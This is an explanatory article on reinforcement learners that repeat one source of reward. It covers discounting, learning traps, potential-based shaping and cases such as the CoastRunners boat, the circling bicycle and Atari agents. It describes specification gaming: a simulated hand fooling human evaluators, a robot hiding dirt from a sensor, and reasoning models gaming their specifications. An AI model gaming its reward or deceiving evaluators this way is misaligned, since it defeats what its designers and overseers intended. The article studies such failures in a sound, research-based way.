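# Reinforcement learners that get stuck on one repeatable source of reward

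## How a learner comes to repeat one source of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It has produced game-playing programs and robot controllers, and is now a standard stage in training large language models. Programs trained this way sometimes find one source of reward they can collect repeatedly and stop trying anything else. In a racing game, a boat circled to collect points and never finished the race. Researchers have described similar behaviour in a simulated bicycle, in exploring agents and in language models. Some of these programs had found the best way to earn the available reward while others had missed a better one, and someone watching could not have told which were which.

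*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the usual definitions of the field's basic terms. The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a simulated room. At each step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the agent starts over.

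The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy interprets this as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so at γ = 0.99 it would last about 100 steps on average. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

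An agent that does not know its environment has to divide its time between exploitation and exploration. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) defines exploitation as seeking short-term reward and exploration as seeking a better understanding of the environment. The two often conflict, because an agent that spends an episode on the best option it knows cannot use that episode to try an unknown one.

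Designers seldom have a numerical measure of what they want. They want the boat to win the race, for example, but they train it on points. The reward the agent trains on is called the proxy reward, and maximizing it may or may not produce the result the designers hoped for. A reward loop is a short sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started and gives a positive reward each time.

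### A goal against a loop

Suppose an agent has two options from its starting position. It can walk ten steps to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 on the tenth step and ends the episode. Or it can step away and back, which gives a reward of 1 on every second step and returns it to where it began. The designers want it to reach the goal.

With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the goal is worth 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1. The loop is worth 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + ..., which sums to 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 49.7. An agent that loops forever is therefore acting optimally under this reward, and the designers would have to raise the reward at the goal to about 54.5 to make walking there the better choice. If the episode instead lasts 15 steps and there is no discounting, the agent can collect the loop's reward only seven times, for a total of 7, so the goal's reward of 10 makes it the better choice.

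| Setting | Return from looping | Return from walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit, γ = 0.99, goal ends the episode | 49.7 | 9.1 |
| 15 steps, no discounting, goal ends the episode | 7 | 10 |
| 15 steps, γ = 0.8, goal ends the episode | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| No time limit, γ = 0.99, goal returns the agent to the start | 49.7 | 95.5 |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the rows differ in the horizon (how long the agent can go on collecting reward), the discount factor, and whether reaching the goal ends the episode. The last of these matters most here. If reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, the agent can collect the goal's reward repeatedly, earning 1 per step compared with 0.5 from the loop. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent loses all the reward it could still have collected.

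*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) showed this last effect experimentally in imitation learning, where the reward measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles a demonstrator's. When that reward was always positive, agents ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task, because finishing would have stopped the reward. Negative rewards produced the opposite bias. In environments where an episode could end in several ways, agents ended it sooner but succeeded less often.

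A time limit can also make the best action depend on how much time is left. In the undiscounted 15-step episode, the agent does best by going round the loop twice to collect 2 and then walking to the goal with one step to spare, for a total of 12, which is more than either plan in the table gives. A policy based only on the agent's position in the room can't follow this plan. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues for including the remaining time in the agent's input for this reason. Without that input, the agent has to choose between always looping and always walking to the goal, and looping yields more reward in episodes of 22 steps or more.

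With no time limit, the loop earns more than the goal at every discount factor, though the gap shrinks to about a fifth near 0.89. In other problems the discount factor alone creates the loop. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a line of six positions with a goal at one end, where the agent minimises costs. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at the other end costs 1 each time, forever. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing is infinite, so the agent should go to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever costs only 10 and walking to the goal costs 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. At 0.95, pushing costs 20 and walking costs 13.1, so the goal is again the better choice. Raising the discount factor can also change the best option more than once. In an example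 from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is better only for discount factors between roughly 0.28 and 0.72.

### Optimal loops and learning traps

An optimal loop is a reward loop that is the best policy under the reward as written, so even a perfect learner would choose it. The top row of the table is an example. The fault lies in the reward, combined with the discount factor and the rule for ending episodes. More exploration will not help, because no better policy exists. The designers have to change the reward, for instance by giving less of it for each repetition.

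A learning trap is a habit that the learner keeps even though another policy would earn more of the same reward. An agent that loops through the undiscounted 15-step episode is in a learning trap because it collects 7 when it could have collected at least 10. The problem is in the learner, so the designers could leave the reward unchanged. Murphy makes much the same distinction between a misspecified reward, which the agent may maximise without benefiting anyone, and a correct reward so sparse that the agent hardly ever encounters it.

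### Why early successes crowd out the rest

A learner can miss a reward of 10 and keep collecting a reward of 1 because it finds the smaller reward far more often. Suppose the agent has four actions at each step and begins by choosing at random. If the reward of 10 lies at the end of a particular ten-step path, the agent reaches it once in 4¹⁰ tries, or about one in a million, while it completes a two-step loop that gives a reward of 1 once in sixteen tries.

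Policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), turn this difference into repeated behavior. The learner plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, then adjusts the network to make an action more likely if the reward that followed was above a reference level, called the baseline, and less likely if it was below. The update doesn't directly reinforce or discourage actions the learner did not try, but they lose probability when other actions gain it, since the probabilities must add up to one.

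In a batch of 1,000 tries, the agent will complete the loop about 60 times and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the goal at all. The goal's reward is ten times as large. But how strongly training reinforces a behaviour on average depends on its reward multiplied by its probability, so the loop starts with an advantage of about 6,500 to 1. After some updates, the agent takes each of the two loop actions nine times in ten. If the path to the goal begins with one of the other three actions, the chance of completing it in any one try has fallen to about one in eight million, even if every later choice on the path is still random.

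In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) worked out this feedback for language models that learn from right and wrong answers. They studied GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of K answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For two correct answers with current probabilities p₁ and p₂, each update changes log(p₁/p₂) by η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂) on average, where η is the learning rate and A is the credit that every correct answer receives. The likelier answer's lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as the gap widens. An answer whose probability falls far below 1/K has little chance of recovering, because it will usually be missing from the sample. In a small test problem with three correct outputs, training concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start, or on a random one when all three started equally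 likely.

All the correct answers in that problem earned the same reward, so the concentration did not reduce the learner's reward. The same process creates a learning trap when the option that drops out would have earned more. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such a case and computed every update exactly, which removed chance. They weighted the training samples towards outputs worth 0.5 and away from outputs worth 1, as a badly chosen hint might. Reward levelled off at 0.5. Without that weighting, training eventually reached outputs worth 1.

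The baseline also affects whether a learner gets stuck. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) examined a choice between two actions, one paying 1 and the other nothing. With the baseline set at −1, both actions pay more than the baseline, so whichever the learner takes becomes more likely, including the worthless one. In 100 runs of 200 steps, between 5 and 22 per cent ended up committed to the worthless action, and the share grew with the size of the updates. Chung and colleagues proved that such a learner has a positive probability of choosing it for ever. With a higher baseline, the learner becomes less likely to repeat what it has just done, which slows learning but makes it harder to get stuck. Their proof concerns natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger corrections for rarely chosen actions, and they showed that the ordinary method does better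 on this problem. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) makes the more general point that an algorithm must commit slowly to inferior actions to be certain of reaching the best policy.

A learner can get stuck despite the classical policy improvement theorem, which Raisbeck and colleagues restate. The theorem holds that in any finite problem of the standard kind, any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing what it does in just one state. But that may be a state the agent never visits. For the looping agent, the improvement might be to take the right final step when standing next to the goal. Because the agent never stands there, the change would add nothing to the return from the starting position, and the learner has no data from which to discover it. Raisbeck and colleagues add that many current problems are infinite, or too large for the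 algorithm built on the theorem.

### Why random jitter does not undo the habit

Most learners keep some randomness in their actions to continue exploring. Under the simplest rule, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Every sequence of actions remains possible, so in principle the agent will leave the loop and find the goal.

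Each random action is chosen independently, so the probability of moving consistently in any direction falls exponentially with the number of steps, as Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) point out in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*. Take ε = 0.1 and four actions, and suppose the habit has spread until the agent prefers the wrong action at every step of the path to the goal. The agent then takes the right action with probability 0.025 at each step, and takes ten right actions in a row with probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. In an open grid, agents with ε up to 0.5 rarely left a narrow band around their usual route. Dabney and colleagues propose picking a random action and repeating it for a random number of steps, which makes long excursions far more common.

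Adding more random noise to the agent's actions is a poor substitute, because it also disrupts what the agent has already learned. In *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot arm that had to reach a peg, grasp it, lift it, carry it to a socket and insert it, with rewards for each stage. PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift, and then stopped improving. The reward for insertion, averaged over five runs, stayed at zero throughout. The arm was in a learning trap, even though it was not going round in a circle, because it kept collecting the partial rewards and missed a larger return that required one more delicate movement. Enough randomness to find that movement by luck would have disturbed the grasp and the lift.

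Minelli and colleagues identify a problem beyond the rarity of successes. Once every attempt ends in the same partial result, no action in the batch looks better than any other, and the updates no longer have a clear direction. They therefore trained a second network to estimate the value of individual actions, and compared the action the arm took with alternatives in the same state. They also set a fixed minimum on the randomness of its actions. The arm left the plateau after about 650 rounds of training and reached roughly 95 per cent of the maximum return. Ordinary PPO with the same minimum still stalled, or left the plateau only much later. Continued exploration was therefore necessary but, on this task, not enough.

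### Telling an optimal loop from a learning trap

The test is to compare what the agent earns with what the intended policy would earn under the same reward. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this on a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10. Two pits are four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. When Jueng changed the pits' usual penalty to a reward of 5, the trained agent went to a pit in all ten runs. It also did so in all ten runs with a pit reward of 20.

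The two results have opposite explanations. The grid is small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly by value iteration. With a pit reward of 5, the optimal policy still goes to the goal, for a discounted return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent had fallen into a learning trap because the pit was nearer, and ending there cut the episode short before the agent could find the goal. With a pit reward of 20, the optimal policy also goes to the pit, for a return of 16.86. The optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. These agents repeated their choice from one episode to the next instead of circling within one, but the same diagnosis applies to loops. Agreement between runs is not evidence for either explanation. Jueng at first thought the agent with the pit reward of 5 was correctly optimizing a bad objective.

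Exact calculation isn't feasible for a modern video game or a language model, but a researcher can estimate the return of the intended behaviour by writing a policy by hand, or recording a competent person, and averaging over many episodes. If the intended policy has a higher return than the loop, the loop is a learning trap. If its return is lower, the fault is in the reward, since a better learner would have no reason to go back to the intended behaviour. This doesn't prove that the loop is optimal, because some other unwanted policy might have a higher return than either.

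The comparison between the goal and the loop has to use the discount factor and ending rule the agent trained with. In the 15-step episode with γ = 0.8, the loop is the best policy under the discounted return that the agent was maximising. A plain count of points gives 10 for the goal and 7 for the loop, which would wrongly suggest a learning trap.

Both faults can occur in one project. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a search algorithm while it ran. They used a problem with a very good policy already known from theory, so they could compare the agents against it. A conventional discount factor consistently hurt performance when episodes differed greatly in length. Removing the discount fixed this for one learning algorithm, but PPO still tended to get stuck on inferior policies, even after an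 extensive search for better settings.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends some simpler checks: whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward, whether a scripted expert can solve the task, and whether the reward arrives later than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If a random policy never reaches the goal, the likely cause is a learning trap. If the goal is beyond the horizon, the likely cause is the objective. In the example, the goal is ten steps away, but the horizon at γ = 0.8 is only five steps. The textbook also warns that a safety filter may replace many proposed actions with the same safe one. The policy will then look in the logs as if it is still exploring, even though the actions that reach the environment hardly vary.

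## The simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and the rule that removes such loops

Designers often add a shaping reward, an extra reward for partial progress, when the real goal is too far away for a learner to reach by chance. The added reward can contain a reward loop. In a well-known early example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports that the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and that one neural network balanced the bicycle while another steered.

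Their learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, it adds the reward just received to γ times its estimate for the next state and action, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. It also keeps eligibility traces, a fading record of recent states and actions, and corrects the estimates for all of them at once. When the bicycle falls, the learner therefore lowers its estimates for the whole run of movements before the fall.

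In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their report that the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20 ...". Randløv and Alstrøm then tied the reward to the bicycle's heading, so that it was highest when the bicycle pointed straight at the goal and negative when it pointed well away.

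### What a lap was worth

Suppose the first reward was 1 for every metre the bicycle moved closer to the goal. If the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal and rides in a circle of 20 metres radius around the start, its distance from the goal varies between 980 and 1,020 metres. Each lap earns 40 as the bicycle approaches the goal and loses nothing as it moves away. After 25 laps it has earned 1,000, as much as it would for riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling for more.

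Circling earns this reward slowly, because the 25 laps cover about 3.1 kilometres and the bicycle gets only about a third as much per metre as it would on the straight route. A larger circle has the same ratio. But the bicycle can keep circling forever. Leaving aside any reward for arriving, this is worth more than riding to the goal only if the effective horizon is longer than about 2,600 metres of riding.

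With a horizon that long, the fault is in the reward. But riding straight for most of the way and then circling just short of the goal would have earned more than circling around the start. The agent may not have found this policy because riding straight was hard to learn. Cook notes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that the 1998 approach took 1,700 practice rides and still did not produce a bicycle that could ride in a straight line.

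A soccer robot had a similar problem. Its designers wanted it to score, and added a reward for reaching the ball. According to Parr (2024) in *Shaping*, the robot "vibrated" against the ball, touching it continually without trying to score. Like the bicycle, it gained reward for entering a good state and lost none by leaving, so it could earn the reward repeatedly by leaving and returning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such bugs to the form of the shaping reward and worked out which form avoids them.

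### Potential-based shaping

The designer first assigns a number to every state, called its potential and written Φ (phi), with higher numbers for more promising states. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the main reward, a shaping reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that this addition does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

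Without discounting, the shaping reward is simply the change in potential. If the agent goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back to s₀, it collects

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0.

In a cycle of any length, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The bicycle would gain 40 on one half of each lap and lose 40 on the other.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, moving right and back again gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent always gains by putting off reaching the goal. Assigning the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 gives the same bonus for moving right but subtracts 3 for moving left. The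 round trip then gives −2, the same as without any bonus.

With discounting, the shaping rewards over an episode add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The neighbouring terms cancel again, making this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the episode goes on, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

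The same argument works from any state s and after any first action. Shaping therefore lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action available in s, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that this shift is the same for every policy, not only the optimal one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Individual steps in a loop can still earn shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, an agent that stayed 1,000 metres away would receive 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 at every step. Over an unlimited episode, those rewards have a discounted total of 1,000. An agent that went to the goal would collect the same discounted total in shaping rewards, so staying away gives no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point against the common claim that a cycle generates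 no shaping reward.

The rule needs one more condition when episodes end, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent stopped. Suppose the bicycle's potential is the number of metres gained since the start, with no discounting. An agent that rides 990 metres and then lets the time run out keeps 990 in shaping rewards. The usual remedy, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adopts, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The last step then subtracts the 990. An agent that reaches the goal loses its shaping rewards in the same way, so the two agents' totals differ only in the main reward.

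### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any transition bonus not derived from a potential will make a worse policy optimal in some task. This is roughly because two routes between the same states can collect different total bonuses. If the main rewards make the route with the smaller bonus only slightly better, adding the bonus reverses the order.

Other bonuses can be harmless in some tasks. In Klassen's row of positions, the bonus of 3 would be harmless if the agent could only move right. The converse applies when a designer wants a guarantee without knowing the main reward or how the environment responds to actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later extended the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

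### The theorem does not guarantee learning

Potential-based shaping cannot turn a loop into the best policy, but the learner may still fail to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes getting potentials from a language model, acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Suppose the goal is behind a long wall and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The shaping reward leads the agent to the wall, and the agent then has to accept a series of negative rewards to walk round it. The optimal policy still does so, but a learner that rarely explores may fall into a learning trap and settle at the wall.

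Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates start at the potential. Shaping of this kind is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how good each state is, which helps explain why the choice of potential matters so much. The proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and it doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

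The best first guess for the potential is the optimal return from each state. With that potential, the optimal return after shaping is zero everywhere, so the learner no longer has to carry information back from a distant goal. Designers don't know the optimal return, but they can approximate it. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the optimal return from the agent's current square.

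Another experiment required the agent to pick up numbered flags in order. The potential rose with the number of flags collected. Because the state included a record of those flags, the agent could not earn the same increase twice, unlike the soccer robot, which could earn its reward again by touching the ball again.

### Shaping in robots and language models

Many robot designers still give shaping rewards directly, for example by rewarding good posture at each step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with potential-based rewards on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The researchers added rewards for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical joints, either directly or as potentials, which rewarded the robot only when its posture improved. They ran each version ten times, along with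 a version that had none of these rewards.

When Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping, it made learning only marginally faster, although earlier studies on grids and simpler machines had reported large gains. Its main benefit was to make the results much less sensitive to the weights on the extra rewards, so the weights were easier to tune.

They also found that the γ in the shaping formula could make learning unstable. They replaced γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while still discounting the return at 0.99, and acknowledged that this technically gives up the guarantee. The change adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at each step, which is 1 per cent of the potential of the state the agent enters. If potentials are positive, the agent gains a little by lingering in good states, but however long it stays, the discounted total of this extra reward can't exceed the highest potential.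 The total from the bicycle's original bonus grew without limit as the horizon lengthened.

The navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of simulated environments, use a similar formula. At each step, the agent's reward is its previous distance from the goal minus its current distance, all multiplied by a constant. The agent loses as much reward for driving away as it gains for driving the same distance closer. The first bicycle experiments lacked this penalty. This formula also leaves out γ, but here the omission adds a small penalty for being far from the goal, which encourages the agent to approach.

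In language-model training, researchers mostly use the theorem as a guide to designing rewards for intermediate steps. *TACO* (2026) trains models that call tools such as search engines or calculators. It scores trial answers at two points in the model's work and rewards the improvement, which is a difference of potentials. *TACO* uses the theorem to argue for this design but claims no guarantee for the whole system, because the training algorithm rescales rewards within groups of answers and a trial answer only approximates the value of the model's position. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is equally cautious about its rewards for individual proof steps, because the true value of an unfinished proof is unknown.

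The standard guarantee does not directly cover potentials that change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives a potential from the predicted length of a language model's output, therefore recommends keeping the predictor fixed while the policy changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a later result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. The terms still cancel if each step subtracts the same potential value that the previous step added, even if the designer has since revised it.

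That result does not cover every learned potential. Behboudian and colleagues examined a method that turned arbitrary advice, such as "move right or down", into a potential for each combination of state and action. Its inventors had argued that it could not change the optimal policy if all the potentials started at zero. But from a later step t onwards, the telescoping sum leaves minus the potential at step t, which is no longer zero and differs between actions, so the advice can change which action ranks highest. A corrected version preserved the optimal policy but no longer sped up learning, even with good advice. Behboudian and colleagues instead let the advice influence the agent's choice of actions directly, and reduced that influence to zero over time.

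Reward functions written by language models can bring back the original problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not follow the potential-based form and so lack its guarantee. A bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time milestone bonus doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

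Even a correct potential cannot remove a loop that the main reward makes worthwhile. Suppose, in the earlier example with γ = 0.99, that the starting position has a potential of 5 and the goal, as a terminal state, has a potential of 0. Shaping lowers the value of looping from 49.7 to 44.7 and the value of walking to the goal from 9.1 to 4.1, so looping is still better by 40.6. The racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* had the same problem, because the points it collected by circling were its main reward.

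## The racing boat that circled for points, and similar loops in other games

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race boats round a course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI added it to an internal set of racing games for testing reinforcement learners, with the game's score as the reward. They assumed that learners with high scores would also finish the race.

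Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in a December 2016 post for OpenAI that the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets. It timed its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

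The comparison with humans does not show what went wrong, because the human players may have been trying to win the race. But Clark and Amodei also reported that the agent scored more than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. By their account, the loop was optimal, or at least could be beaten only by another way of farming points. More exploration would not have fixed the problem, because an agent that found the finish line would have earned less by racing to it and would have gone back to the lagoon.

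Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, agree that the reward made circling the optimal policy, but they call the points for targets a shaping reward rather than the game's own score. If they are right, a designer could remove the faulty points and still train the boat on the main reward. But Clark and Amodei mention no reward other than the points for targets, so removing them might have left the boat with nothing to learn from.

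Their short post omits the learning algorithm, the number of runs, the raw scores, the discount factor and the rule for ending a race. Some of these could change the diagnosis. Racing could be the better policy if the time limit were short enough, as in the earlier example of a goal and a loop, and the agent may have been maximising a discounted return instead of the plain score. It is also unclear whether every run found the lagoon. The AI Incident Database catalogues the case as *Incident 65* and lists the post as the only report of it.

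### What became of the proposed remedies

Besides more careful reward design, Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations, human feedback and transfer from similar games. They argued that an agent that imitates people would finish the race, because the vast majority of people try to. Imitation needs no reward function, but on its own it produces poor play in most Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine of these games without showing them the score. Agents that learned from demonstrations and about 1,000 judgements of which of two clips showed better play beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. In most of these experiments, a program made the judgements using the game's hidden score.

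Demonstrations helped most where the agent would otherwise have missed the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are far apart, Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from judgements alone but learned when they also had demonstrations. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) used only one recorded game, which scored 71,500 points. The agent beat that score by collecting more diamonds, and it used a key that the researchers had not known would reappear after a while. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall.

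That agent was still trained to score points, and the demonstration only helped it find them. A demonstration can help an agent that is stuck because it hasn't found a better strategy, but it doesn't stop a loop from being the best strategy. A boat trained in the same way could have followed the demonstrated race at first and later left it to circle in the lagoon.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an experiment that combined demonstrations with a change to the reward, though it did not involve a loop. A simulated cleaning robot earned reward whenever a sensor stopped reading a square as dirty, whether the robot carried the dirt to a bin or covered it with a rug. After training on the sensor alone, it delivered none of the four pieces of dirt. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt, which had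 earned 1, and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two pieces. In an earlier version, new experience had overwritten the demonstrations in the learner's memory, and the robot's performance had fallen back towards its original level. Osei tested only one room layout.

Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an agent on such feedback. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that predict these choices. If the rewards it assigns add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over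 the second, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people continue to judge new clips. This feedback can replace the objective built into a game's score. In the racing game Enduro, for example, players usually try to pass other cars, but Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to stay level with them. Neither they nor Ibarz and colleagues tried the method on CoastRunners, and a person who sees two seconds of a boat hitting targets might not notice that it is going in circles.

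Human feedback can also create loops. When Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons only at the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Ibarz and colleagues also found "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour because human judges had tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips where it seemed to be heading in a promising direction.

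Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents with frozen reward networks from successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed. When feedback continued throughout training, such drops in score were only temporary, because judges could mark down an exploit once it became common. This depends on the judges recognising the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that it looked to human evaluators as if it was grasping the object.

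No one seems to have directly followed up the idea of transfer from similar games, which was to infer from many racing games that finishing usually matters and to reward the boat accordingly. Clark and Amodei warned that this inference could fail. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant even where it was dangerous.

None of this work has eliminated the wider problem of specification gaming, in which a system scores highly by doing something its designers do not want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Common countermeasures applied when the models were in use reduced it but did not eliminate it.

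### Jumping in Krull, firing in Gopher and collecting bonuses in Bank Heist

Researchers had seen repetitive play in Atari games before the boat race. In *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Defazio and Graepel (2014) tested six learning algorithms on up to 55 games, usually with five runs of 5,000 episodes per game. They watched videos of some of the trained agents and found that most used a very simple sequence of movements while holding down the fire button. In Krull, agents jumped repeatedly, which gave a very high score. In Gopher, one agent moved to a fixed point to the right of where it started and fired repeatedly, which worked because the computer-controlled enemy was so simple.

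The evidence does not show whether these were optimal loops or learning traps. Defazio and Graepel gave no scores for the individual games and did not compare the repeated moves with better play. They found that reward often levelled off below the best possible level, and at different levels in different runs, which suggests learning traps in at least some games. But each learner received the screen as a coarse grid of coloured blocks and estimated an action's value by adding up weights for the colours present, so a better policy may have existed that no setting of those weights could express. In that case, longer training would not have helped.

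They also suggested an unexpected role for random actions, which did little for exploration but seemed to help by interrupting ineffective repetition.

Seaquest provides clearer evidence of a learning trap. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. Defazio and Graepel found that random actions never made the submarine surface and then dive again, as the game requires, and their agents mostly fired while moving diagonally down to the left and right. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) saw agents trained by a quite different method dive to the bottom, shoot left and right, and run out of oxygen. In three runs of their main method, the final policies averaged about 950, 1,200 and 2,850 points. The two weaker runs missed reward that the same method and network could reach.

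More powerful learners also fell into loops. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained two of the strongest general agents of the time on 61 games. In Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level, the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out, and never reached a good score. They reported very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. They had replaced the usual limit on playing time with a rule that ended a game after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours regardless. An agent that kept collecting a small bonus would not trigger the five-minute rule.

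Judged by game score, these were learning traps, and Toromanoff and colleagues call the policies sub-optimal. But they trained the agents with every reward limited to between −1 and 1, a common technique used so that one set of training parameters can work for every game. A bonus of 10 and a prize of 1,000 then count the same. In Bowling, the limit clearly made avoiding strikes the best policy, and the agent learned to do so. Ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which the agent receives as 1, so it gets more reward by knocking down the pins one by one.

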